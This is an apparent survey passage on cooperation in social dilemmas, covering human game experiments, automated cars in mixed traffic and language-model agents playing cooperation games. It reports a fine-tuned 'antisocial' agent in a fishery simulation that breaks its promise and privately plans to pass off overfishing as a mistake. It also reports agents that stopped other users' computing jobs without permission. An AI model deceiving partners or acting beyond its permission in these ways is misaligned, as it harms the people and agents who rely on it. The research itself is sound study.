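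Everyone knows when such a game will end, so a selfish player defects in round 10, when the partner can no longer retaliate. If both expect this, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 9, and by the same logic cooperation can unravel back to round 1. People did defect earlier and earlier during the first week, but from about day 7 the pattern stayed the same until the experiment ended. Overall cooperation remained above 84%.

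Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 players, or 38%, who nearly always cooperated until their partner defected, even after many others had exploited them. The rest typically cooperated for most of a game and then defected in one of the last few rounds. In simulations where 40% of players were steadfast cooperators, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. It unravelled completely when there were none, and the threshold between the two outcomes was about 10%.

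The payoffs show where this threshold comes from. Suppose a share a of people are steadfast and everyone else always defects. A selfish player could also always defect, or could cooperate until round 10. Against a steadfast partner, waiting until round 10 earns 52 points and defecting at once earns 34. Against a defector, waiting earns 28 and defecting at once earns 30. Waiting is better on average if

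$$18a > 2(1-a), \quad \text{or} \quad a > 0.1$$

With these payoffs, the threshold share of steadfast cooperators is one divided by the number of rounds, so five-round games would need 20%. Above the threshold, selfish players have a reason to cooperate for most of the game because it lets them profit from steadfast partners for longer.

The steadfast players earned less than the others on every day after the first. If, for example, 40% are steadfast and everyone else defects from round 9, a steadfast player earns 46.4 points per game and the others earn 47.6. If everyone always defected, they would all earn 30. Steadfast cooperators therefore earn much more than they would if everyone defected, but slightly less than the other players. If players copied whoever earned more, steadfast cooperators would gradually disappear.

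They didn't disappear during the experiment, perhaps because the conditions made such copying difficult. Players saw their own earnings and their current partner's moves, but not how well different strategies did across the population. In the exit survey, some steadfast players said they cared about fairness or their partners' welfare, while others considered cooperation the best long-run plan. Some of the other players also started out cooperating but gave up after being exploited repeatedly. The 38% includes only those who held out, whereas a one-day experiment would have overestimated their share by counting players who later gave up.

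More than 80% of Mao and colleagues' participants cooperated in the first round on day 1, compared with 40% to 60% in most earlier experiments. The participants could also infer that they would meet the same people again, though they couldn't recognise them.

Fixed agents could follow the steadfast players' rule without becoming discouraged. They should work as well as people do with selfish players who learn from experience, because those players respond only to their partner's behaviour. But the American results in one-shot games suggest that some people who wouldn't betray another person in round 10 would betray a machine. The agent's rule limits the damage, because the agent stops cooperating for the rest of the game once its partner defects. If the partner defects in the last round, the agent loses 4 points.

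## Automated cars and AI route choosers among human drivers

The steadfast players in the 20-day experiment stopped cooperating with a partner who had exploited them. A driver on a busy road can't single out exploiters this way, because one car's restraint helps everyone behind it or on the same route. A cooperative car therefore mostly helps people who give nothing back, and whether anybody would want one depends largely on how much worse off it makes its user.

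### Taking the slower road

Suppose two roads lead into a city. The fixed road always takes an hour. The time on the variable road is proportional to the share of cars on it, so it takes 12 minutes if a fifth of the cars use it and an hour if all of them do. Selfish drivers all choose the variable road because it is never slower than the fixed one, so everybody takes an hour.

If a share a of the cars, up to one half, cooperatively takes the fixed road, the cooperators still need 1 hour and the rest need 1 − a. The average time is

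$$a + (1-a)^2 = 1 - a + a^2$$

When 20% of cars cooperate (a = 0.2), their trips still take 60 minutes, as everyone's did before, while the other cars take 48. The average falls to about 50 minutes, but all the time saved goes to the other drivers. The average is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half the cars cooperate.

A lone cooperator loses nothing, so cooperation can start without a cluster, but other drivers have no reason to join. The temptation to leave grows as more people cooperate, with a cooperator who switches to the variable road saving 12 minutes at a = 0.2 and 30 minutes at a = 0.5. If people copy whoever arrives sooner, cooperation slowly dies out. Under the replicator dynamics, each halving of the cooperators' share takes nearly twice as long as the one before, because the other drivers' advantage shrinks as cooperators become rarer.

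Adopters break even only because the two roads were equally slow to begin with. If the fixed road took 66 minutes, each cooperator would lose 6 minutes outright. If it took 54, a tenth of the selfish drivers would already be using it, and everyone would take 54 minutes. The first cooperators would then achieve nothing, because for each one who took the fixed road, a selfish driver would move to the variable road. Other drivers would save time only once cooperators exceeded a tenth of the traffic. (Cooperating agents displaced cooperating people in the snowdrift game in the same way.)

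Drivers could share the gain by taking turns, as households can with cheap electricity. If half the drivers took the fixed road each day and the two halves alternated, everyone would average 45 minutes.

### Directing only some of the cars

An operator that controls a whole fleet can have its cars take turns. In the table, the cooperative cars belong to one fleet, which sends either all or half of them to the fixed road and rotates them from day to day.

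| Fleet's share of all cars | Fleet cars on the fixed road | Fleet's average (minutes) | Other drivers (minutes) | Everyone's average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | 60 | 48 | 50.4 |
| 20% | half | 57 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 50% | all | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 50% | half | 52.5 | 45 | 48.8 |

Sending half of the fleet's cars to the fixed road shortens the average trip for its users, although other drivers gain more. It is also the best choice for a fleet that cares only about its own users, because the cars it keeps on the other road travel faster. If a fleet with a share a of all cars sends a fraction s of them to the fixed road, its average time is 1 − as(1 − s) hours, which is lowest at s = 1/2 whatever the size of the fleet. But each user could do better still by leaving the fleet, and would save an average of 3 minutes a trip if the fleet had 20% of all cars.

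*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (Kolarich and Mehr, 2022) studies a planner who directs the automated cars for the benefit of all traffic, knowing that human drivers will respond selfishly. Kolarich and Mehr measured the harm from selfish driving by the *price of anarchy*, which is the total travel time under selfish choices divided by the lowest possible total. In the two-road example, this ratio is 60/45, or 4/3. They proved that their method reduces the price of anarchy in road networks of any shape if the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic.

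Their method extends a strategy called SCALE, which spreads the directed cars over the roads in the same proportions as the best plan for all traffic. In the example, the best plan puts half the cars on each road, so SCALE would send half the fleet to the fixed road. As the table shows, with a 20% fleet this milder approach saves an average of 5.4 minutes per car, compared with 9.6 if the whole fleet takes the fixed road.

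Directing the automated cars doesn't always help, however. Automated cars may be able to follow one another closely and so take up less of the road than human-driven ones. Suppose they take up almost no room, nine cars in ten are automated, and the variable road takes an hour when all the human drivers use it. If everyone chooses selfishly, all the cars can end up on that road and take an hour. If the human drivers took the fixed road instead, they would still need an hour, but the automated cars would need almost no time, and the average would fall to 6 minutes.

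This is a version of an example in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018), which proves that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when the two kinds of car affect congestion differently. A planner who controls only the automated cars can't achieve any of the gain here, because moving them frees no space. The gain would require the human drivers to yield, and they would get nothing for it.

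### AI agents that misjudged other drivers

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari let language models choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players on it. If the players split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes and nobody can gain by switching. That split also gives the lowest average time, so this isn't a social dilemma, even if the players are selfish.

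The first experiments used groups of 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, over 60 rounds. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes.

The agents apparently expected the others to follow the tip, so they stayed on their road. About 96% ended up on the same road, day after day. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the trip takes 95 minutes on the crowded road, and an agent who switched alone would take 26. Hardly any switched, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds.

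The harm came from every agent reacting in the same way. When all 20 agents in a group saw the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes. When 5 of them got the tip and warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes, because those 5 offset the others' tendency to rush to the faster road. When all 20 got the tip and warning instead, the average rose to 95 minutes.

Two other models reacted less extremely to the warning. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason before answering also prevented the lock-in. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Better reasoning therefore does not reliably prevent crowding, perhaps because an agent that thinks harder about what others will do can still reach the same conclusion as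 its copies.

People did much better. Six groups of 20 people who received the tip and the warning averaged 61.8 minutes, about what they would have achieved by tossing coins. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so they largely balanced one another.

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed groups, again with 20 players who received the tip and the warning. People knew that some players were AIs, but not how many. The table also includes the groups of only people or only agents, which played at other times.

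| Agents among 20 players | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Everyone's average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

These agents left the faster road to other players because they mispredicted what the others would do, not because they had been designed or told to cooperate. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people saved about 16 minutes compared with an even split, and the agents lost about 20.

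Yielding on this scale helped the people but not the group as a whole. If one of the 15 agents had moved to the people's road, it would have cut its travel time from 80 to 44 minutes and also lowered the group's average. The five people could hardly have lowered the average any further themselves, because 15 agents on one road keep it at 70 minutes or more whatever the people do.

The agents' rigidity did little damage when they made up no more than half the group, because enough people were left to fill the other road. People took the road recommended by the tip 65% of the time with 5 agents, 83% with 10 and 91% with 15. They adapted without knowing much about their groups. When they were asked afterwards what share of the players had been AIs, they guessed 63% to 69% on average, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. They seem to have learned just from their travel times, since they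 changed roads after 73% of slow days and 22% of fast ones.

In all eight sets of groups, road use became more uneven as the number of agents rose. Some sets shared recruitment periods, so they may not be fully independent. In every condition, the agents were instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

Ezaki and colleagues assigned travel times to agents that had no owners. If each agent had acted for an owner, an owner who noticed the pattern could have saved 36 minutes a day by ignoring the agent's advice. Owners would probably keep dropping their agents until only about half the drivers still used one, when the roads would be balanced and dropping an agent would no longer save time. Such a mixture could last, but it would bring no benefit over an all-human group.

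### One car that calms twenty

A cooperative car can also help without changing its route. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and farther back cars may have to stop. The resulting *stop-and-go wave* moves backwards along the road and wastes fuel because drivers keep braking and accelerating. A car can absorb the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. The gap in front of it grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car slows down, so the cars behind have less reason to brake.

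*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every experiment while people controlled all the cars, and faded when one car switched to automatic speed control. The cars then used up to 40% less fuel than they had in the waves, and traffic flow rose by up to 15%. In one of the three experiments, a trained human driver who held a set average speed also calmed the traffic, so the rule doesn't require a sophisticated machine.

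The setting was favourable in several ways. There was only one lane, and Stern and colleagues had told the drivers not to pass the car ahead, so nobody could enter the gap. The cooperative car also benefited from smoothing the traffic behind it, because on a circular track those were the same cars it was following. On an open road, the benefit goes to cars behind it that it may never encounter again. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) add in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that waves on the test track were about ten times as frequent as on real motorways, and that the cars drove below 30 miles per hour.

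*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review of this research, reports that the traffic wave returned when the automated car went back to human driving at the end of the experiment.

### A hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022, the research consortium CIRCLES put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A central computer combined traffic reports with data from the cars and suggested a speed for each stretch of road. In 97 of the cars, software trained by reinforcement learning used this suggestion to adjust the ordinary adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. Cameras along four miles of the highway recorded every vehicle.

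There were too few controlled cars to remove all the waves, as the consortium had expected. Lee and colleagues' results are mainly individual episodes. On 16 November, for example, two cars with active controllers dampened a wave. It grew again as it passed four cars whose controllers were off, then shrank when it reached several cars with active ones. This pattern suggests that the controllers helped, but waves also grow and shrink by themselves.

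One of the 100 cars ran a different controller, and the evidence for its effect is more precise. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) compared the variance of speeds in front of this car and behind it as it met one wave. The variance was 52% lower over the first 600 metres behind the car and 22% lower over the first kilometre, but over 1.4 kilometres it was slightly higher than in front. The paper's introduction gives 1.4 kilometres as the distance behind the car over which the variance halved, but that is the distance measured in front of it. The result comes from one car meeting one wave, although the same wave continued undamped in a lane without a controlled car.

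If cars in dense traffic are about 25 metres apart, 600 metres holds 24 of them, so a motorway would need about one controlled car in every 25 in each lane, or 4%. A simulation based on recorded trips on the same motorway somewhat supports this estimate. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) report fuel savings of more than 15% on trips with many waves when 4% of cars were controlled.

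The 100 cars fell well short of this. Hayat and colleagues expected the cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic, and the controllers were active only 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day. If the cars made up 2% of traffic, active cars in the same lane would have been about 3.3 kilometres apart on the first day and 1.6 on the second. If each calmed 600 metres of traffic, they could have affected less than a fifth of the road on the first day and a little more than a third on the second.

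Ji and colleagues list a larger saving for the reinforcement-learning controllers described in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025), a 12% to 16% reduction in carbon dioxide based on field data. That figure can hardly apply to all the traffic on the motorway. Using nine weeks of camera data, Ji and colleagues estimate that passenger cars would emit 10% to 14% less, depending on the lane, if all of them drove as smoothly as possible with up to 160 metres of additional gap. The two figures come from different emission models, but a few controlled cars in every hundred are unlikely to save more than perfect smoothing by everyone would.

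### Who pays for the gaps

A car may need a gap of up to 320 metres to absorb a traffic wave, and drivers in the next lane will see that gap as empty space. Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, other cars cut into such gaps and impatient drivers tailgated the controlled car.

The user of the controlled car loses little time when other cars cut in. If a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour, each cut-in delays the controlled car and everyone behind it by about two seconds, so 30 cut-ins delay the user by about a minute. Drivers who were behind the other car in its old lane gain the same amount of time, so a cut-in mostly moves delay from one lane to another.

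The extra fuel use and rougher ride may matter more. After a cut-in, the controlled car has to slow down to restore its gap, and a close cut-in can switch the controller off, as Hayat and colleagues report. *Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency in a Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) simulated cut-ins near a junction, using a model fitted to more than 100,000 real lane changes. It found that an automated car could save substantially more fuel if it handled these cut-ins well. The adopter therefore bears part of the harm from cut-ins, but some of that harm depends on the controller's design.

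Cutting in also hurts the drivers behind the controlled car, who lose some of the smoothing. Lichtlé and colleagues simulated 200 cars with and without lane changes. With 4% controlled cars, waves faded less when human drivers could cut in, but the road carried more cars because those drivers used space that large gaps would have wasted. Cutting in therefore partly exploits the cooperative car, but it also restores some of the road capacity that the car had taken from everybody.

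Developers can limit the gaps, but this weakens the smoothing. In Lichtlé and colleagues' simulation, the car had to accelerate once its gap exceeded both 120 metres and six seconds of driving. In most of the 100 cars on Interstate 24, the cruise control offered only following distances of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, although the software could open a larger gap by lowering the set speed. The software couldn't set the speed more than 15 miles per hour below the car's recent average, partly to keep the car's driving acceptable to others.

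Unlike a driver who takes the slower road, the user of a wave-damping car probably gains in absolute terms. Ji and colleagues' 10% to 14% fuel saving applies to a car that drives more smoothly without taking longer. Their calculation assumes that nobody cuts in and that the car knows the coming traffic perfectly, so a real user would save less. But saving even a few per cent of the fuel for a congested commute could outweigh a minute's delay.

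The system's owner is less likely to gain relative to other drivers. Those just behind also get a smoother ride, without having to leave a gap or put up with cut-ins. Someone who compared fuel bills with theirs would see little reason to buy the system, but could still find it better than driving without it, especially at the front of a line where no other car is smoothing the traffic.

Even people who have the system may not use it. The drivers on Interstate 24 were hired for the test and told to turn on the controller whenever they were in their assigned lane, yet it was off for most of the first day of the two-day test. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement on the second day partly to more reliable communication and partly to drivers growing more comfortable with the automation. Ordinary owners would have no such instructions and could turn the system off whenever another car cut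 in.

Trucks may be a better place to start. Ji and colleagues estimate that smoother driving would cut a truck's emissions by about twice the percentage it would cut a car's. A haulage company that pays for a whole fleet's fuel also has a stronger reason than most commuters to keep the system on, regardless of how much nearby drivers benefit.

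## Language-model agents in populations of mixed motives

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and works out what to do, whereas the wave-damping cars follow rules that engineers wrote. Its developer may therefore not know whether it will cooperate, reciprocate or exploit others, so researchers find out by having models play games.

In a typical test, a program sends each agent the rules, the payoffs and the history so far. The agent replies with a move, the program calculates the payoffs, and the next round begins. Some researchers instead ask a model once for a complete strategy, have it turn the strategy into code, and let the resulting programs play each other. This makes it practical to test hundreds of agents.

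Researchers can create a population with mixed motives by telling some copies of a model to cooperate, training one copy differently, or grouping models from several companies. They can also add selection, so that agents with higher payoffs gain followers. Results vary so much between models that each result applies only to the models tested, and companies have already replaced many of those models.

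### Telling some agents to cooperate

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, formed groups of five copies of one model. Each pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and then everyone played again without knowing which partner was which. In some groups, no agent had special instructions. In others, two or all five of the agents had a prompt to act as a "resilient cooperator", a role based on the steadfast players in the 20-day human experiment.

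The table compares how often the unprompted agents cooperated in groups with two resilient cooperators and in groups with none. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, while instruction-tuned models answer more directly.

| Model | Type | Change in cooperation by unprompted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | +12 points |
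| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning | +1 point |
| Gemma-3-12B | instruction-tuned | −9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | −12 points |

On average, the unprompted reasoning models cooperated 9 points more often, while the unprompted instruction-tuned models cooperated 10 points less often. The increase may have been limited to matches with the resilient cooperators. These made up half of each unprompted agent's partners, so Qwen's 14-point increase could come entirely from cooperating 28 points more often with them.

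The prompt gives selfish partners little reason to cooperate. It recommends answering a defection mildly, such as by defecting for one round, and then trying to cooperate again. Against an agent that did exactly this, a partner who always defected would earn 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, or 30 points over ten rounds, the same as from steady cooperation. The steadfast people, who didn't forgive a defection within the same game, were much harder to exploit.

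Another obstacle is that a model may reason as if each round were the only one. In a related test against fixed opponents, Qwen estimated in its written reasoning that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the partner will react in later rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated more in the mixed groups, while Llama hardly changed. All five models are small, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models would do.

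### One different agent in a fishery

Cooperation is harder to protect when everyone draws on the same resource, because nobody can punish one member without hurting the rest. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) simulates a lake with 100 tons of fish and five agents, each told to maximise its own long-term income. Every month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to a limit of 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

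When all five agents ran on Qwen3-32B, the lake's fish stock lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. Kumar and colleagues then replaced one agent with a copy they had trained on thousands of invented documents about people who use AI. The documents described these people as mostly trying to help others for the *prosocial* copy, and as mostly trying to exploit others for the *antisocial* copy. The training was meant to change the model's expectations of people, not to teach it to overfish.

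With one antisocial agent, groups lasted 3.7 months on average, and none of the 15 lasted 12 months. In the first month, this agent caught 23.3 tons on average while the others caught 10 tons each, which left about 73 tons for the second month instead of 100. With one prosocial agent, everyone caught 10 tons in the first month, and 14 of 15 groups lasted all 12 months.

In one run that Kumar and colleagues describe, the other agents seem to have tried to save the lake. The antisocial agent caught 30 tons in the first month, promised to keep to 10, and then caught 12 in each of the next two months, having planned in its private notes to pass off the excess as a mistake. Thirty tons were left by the fourth month, so the other four agents must have cut their combined catch from 40 tons to about 23 a month. The antisocial agent then took 15 tons, all that the lake could replace, and the lake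 collapsed.

The antisocial agent caught 69 tons in those four months, far more than any of its neighbours, but it could have caught 120 by cooperating and taking 10 a month for a year. Because it still caught the most in the group, anyone who copied the most successful agent would have copied this one.

The experiment could show harm more easily than benefit, because the original groups already lasted 12 months and a prosocial agent had nothing to improve. Groups of five prosocial agents did worse than the original groups, and only 6 of 15 lasted the year. This may be partly because some of the trained models still made formatting errors in their replies. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced one agent in groups running on OLMo-3.1-32B, although half of the OLMo groups collapsed even without a replacement.

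Too much restraint can also harm a population. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed populations of language-model agents that shared a resource. Some altruistic populations harvested too little and starved, and smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish. Mixed populations didn't consistently do best.

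### A group that fails by two units

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, published in October 2026, examines whether models that cooperate are responding to their situation. It tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, and reaching the target benefits the group only if p is above one half.

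In single-model groups, all models except Grok contributed about 20 units each whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Grok usually contributed much more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, although this cost them money and helped nobody. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but both still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. Their cooperation therefore looks more like a habit of paying an equal share than a judgment about the stakes.

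Gemini agents' habit of contributing exactly 20 units each often fails in mixed groups. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the other five players are Gemini agents that contribute exactly 20 each, the pool ends at 118, short of the target. Only 11 of 30 such groups reached the target, while groups of six Gemini agents always did.

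At 90% risk, Qwen loses heavily by saving 2 units. If it had paid them, it would have kept 20 units for certain, but now it has a 10% chance of keeping 22, worth 2.2 on average. It is still the richest player in the group, because the Gemini agents' remaining 20 units are worth only 2.0 each on average.

This small lead decides the outcome if agents copy those who earn more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* calculated the results under the Fermi rule with β = 1. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen at every risk level studied. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 whose members played in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk, because agents could also compare themselves with members of groups that had succeeded. The switch to Gemini occurred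 in populations as small as seven or eight, so a small increase in population can be enough to stop agents from copying a harmful rival.

A generous agent can help a group succeed, but usually lowers its own earnings by doing so. One Grok agent among five Qwen agents was enough for most groups to reach the target. But Grok earned less than any other model that played alongside it, and some of those models contributed less when they played with it. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok agents, which fits the hybrid collective-risk model's prediction that players contribute less when agents contribute for them.

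### What selection does under different rules

Copying can also strengthen cooperation if the rules reward cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points.

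In one-shot games without added rules, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They calculated average payoffs in an even mixture of the six models, and again after 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

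| Arrangement | Even mixture | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can play for the agents | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation based on a partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation that includes earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |

Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 2 each, two defectors receive 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator receives 3 while the cooperator receives 0. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. A mediator can have much the same effect if it cooperates on its users' behalf when everyone uses it and defects otherwise, because using it then never leaves a player worse off than defecting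 alone.

Reputation worked badly because the models used it mainly to punish. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so a good reputation earned very little. (The design of the reputation games did not allow a calculation of selection.)

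The mixture also affects which model looks best. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the even mixture but the second-lowest after selection. It defected occasionally, which probably raised its payoff only while some of the other models were easy to exploit. Across all four games with contracts, Claude's score, by contrast, rose from 0.56 to 0.80 as the models that took advantage of it became rarer. A user who chose an agent by its early payoffs could therefore choose one that would soon do badly.

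These results come from only three repetitions of each combination of models, so the averages are more reliable than any single ranking. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. Selection led to cooperation when it started from an even mixture of six models, but this doesn't show that cooperation would spread if it were rare at first.

### Starting with an aggressive majority

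Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested a less favourable start, with 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative and 2 neutral agents. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 strategies of each kind for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher payoffs then left more copies, until only one kind remained. If payoffs made no difference, the population would end up all aggressive 67% of the time.

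| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive agents take over, no errors | Aggressive agents take over, 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 63% |

When no moves are reversed by accident, the cooperative minority does well partly because each match lasts 1,000 rounds. In matches that long, tit for tat can invade once it makes up about 0.05% of the population, so two agents out of twelve are far more than enough. With Claude's strategies, a cooperative agent initially earns about 2.19 per round and an aggressive one about 1.32. If one move in ten is reversed by accident, agents with conditional strategies punish one another for mistakes and lose most of this advantage.

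The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 65% of runs without errors, up from 24%. When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive ones took over 59% of the time, up from 12%.

A takeover by "aggressive" agents doesn't always end cooperation, because the label describes what the prompt asked for, and the resulting strategies were sometimes fairly cooperative. Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round against each other, not far below the 3 that two cooperators earn. The original ones earned only 1.00.

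Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached a more pessimistic result in larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote "collective" and "selfish" strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared resource. Populations of 512 simulated users then copied one another's choice of model and attitude by the Fermi rule. With groups of 64 agents, the larger of the two sizes in this simulation, the populations ended up mostly selfish and average payoffs were low.

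The difference between the two studies isn't surprising, because a conditional strategy can respond directly to its partner in a match between two agents. In a group of 64, each agent sees only how many others cooperated, so it can't reward or punish anyone in particular. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, an agent also gets back only 1/32 of each unit it contributes. A user whose agent always contributes will copy a user whose agent never contributes with a probability of about 58%, which is only slightly above even odds but enough to drive out cooperation over many rounds of copying.

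### One agent for each user or one for all

A group of agents can also do badly without anyone trying to exploit the others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, to a single agent, the *coordinator*, that served all the users. They didn't tell the agents in the teams to be selfish. Each agent worked for its own user and could send messages to the others.

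In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget that is too small for all their computing jobs. In another, four programmers want to get their changes into a software release before a deadline. In a third, patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it shows the percentage of urgent cases the agents resolved.

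| Setting | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

Much of the loss on the shared budget came from agents that did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so it may have helped the group while harming particular users.

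Separate agents can do well with the right organisation. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator on the shared budget, though teams of sixteen did not. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So the comparison doesn't show that people have to give up their own agents to get good results.

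It also provides little evidence about whether users would accept a coordinator. A coordinator serving the whole group may postpone somebody's less important job, and that person might do better with their own agent. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test partial adoption, in which some users share a coordinator while others keep separate agents.

### Why prompted agents are poor substitutes for people

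These experiments are direct evidence about language-model agents, but only indirect evidence about the people who might use them. An agent with a selfish prompt has no money at stake, doesn't resent being exploited and can't decide to stop using its assistant. In the studies with selection, a formula determines which agents gain followers. That formula is an assumption about the choice that matters most for delegated agents, which is whether a person keeps an agent after seeing what it earned.

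Models can also resemble people on average while differing as individuals. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used nine openly available models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Llama 4 came closest to the human average. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did.

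On a regular grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, about 9% of the people but practically none of the agents would have cooperated more than 60% of the time. A simulation with such uniform agents would lack the unusually cooperative minority that can sustain cooperation among people. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made some results more human-like but didn't correct this difference.

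Many of the groups were also small. Willis and colleagues tried different mixtures of collective and selfish strategies in groups of up to 256 agents, but the tests with resilient cooperators, the fishery and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used groups of only five or six. Replacing one agent in a group of five changes the share of cooperators by 20 percentage points, so these tests can't locate a threshold such as the 6% that tit for tat needs in a ten-round game.
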